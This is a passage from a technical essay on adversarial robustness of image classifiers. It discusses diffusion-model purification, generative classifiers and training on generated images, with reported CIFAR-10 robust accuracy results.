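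An attacker who makes realistic changes should then be able to get past the defence. AdvDiff makes such changes by using a diffusion model to produce its adversarial images. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025), it reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.42% to 21.56%, while the paper's own defence reached 33.97%. The misclassified images lie where the generator puts realistic pictures, so moving them towards denser regions does little to correct the errors.

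Purification is a more direct test of density than randomised smoothing because it leaves the classifier and its boundary unchanged. But it also shrinks the attacker's changes, which has much the same effect as widening the margin.

### Classifying by density

A generative classifier uses densities to choose the label. It estimates how probable the image would be among images of cats, of dogs and so on, adjusts for how common each class is, and returns the most probable class. With perfect estimates, this would be the Bayes-optimal classifier. Liu and Wei note that researchers have used diffusion models this way as robust classifiers.

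Such a classifier needs very precise ratios between the class densities, though the image doesn't need to have a high density. The two models that Guth and colleagues trained on separate images differed by about 0.1 dB/dim, which would be a factor of 10^31 for a CIFAR-10 picture. A generative classifier can still work if the errors are nearly the same for every class and cancel out, but an attacker can look for images where they don't. The generative digit model that Goodfellow and colleagues tested had a low error on ordinary images but still failed on nearly all adversarial examples.

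### Training on generated images

If networks are fragile because they have seen too few images, a generator can supply more. A good generator increases the number of training images without changing the density of the data. Sparse regions get more images only in proportion to their share of the probability, so unusual kinds of pictures remain just as rare relative to the rest.

There is good evidence that adversarial training lacks data. Ding and colleagues found that a wide network trained on original CIFAR-10 images withstood attacks on 90.3% of its training images but only 43.2% of test images. A network a quarter as wide withstood attacks on 50.4% of training images and 45.5% of test images, so the wide network's extra capacity had gone into fitting the training set. Robust accuracy on test images kept rising as they added training images, up to the full size of the dataset, whereas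 on MNIST it stopped improving at about 27,000 images.

Nie and colleagues list CIFAR-10 results for networks of one design, which allow a rough comparison. Gowal and colleagues (2021) added generated images to adversarial training and found that diffusion models supplied the best ones. Their network reached 65.24% accuracy under attack, compared with 59.18% for a network trained on the original images alone and 62.70% for the best network trained with additional real photographs. Under L2 attacks of length 0.5, Sehwag and colleagues (2021), who also used generated images, reached 75.39%, compared with 72.85% for another network of the same design. The training methods also differed in other ways, so these gaps of a few points do not measure the effect of the images alone.

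Generated images must help by changing what the network learns across the gaps between training images, perhaps by making it harder to fit the peculiarities of individual pictures. They can't help by filling the gaps, since that would take roughly 10^30 times as many images as CIFAR-10 has, even by the low estimate of its dimension used earlier.

A generator can also pass its mistakes on to the classifier. If it makes a picture of a deer when asked for a horse, the classifier receives a picture of a deer labeled as a horse. When such errors are systematic, more pictures from the same generator will not correct them.

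The best CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's compilation, which runs to 2024, has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, ten points higher than Gowal and colleagues' network. Larger networks and other changes in training may account for part of the rise.
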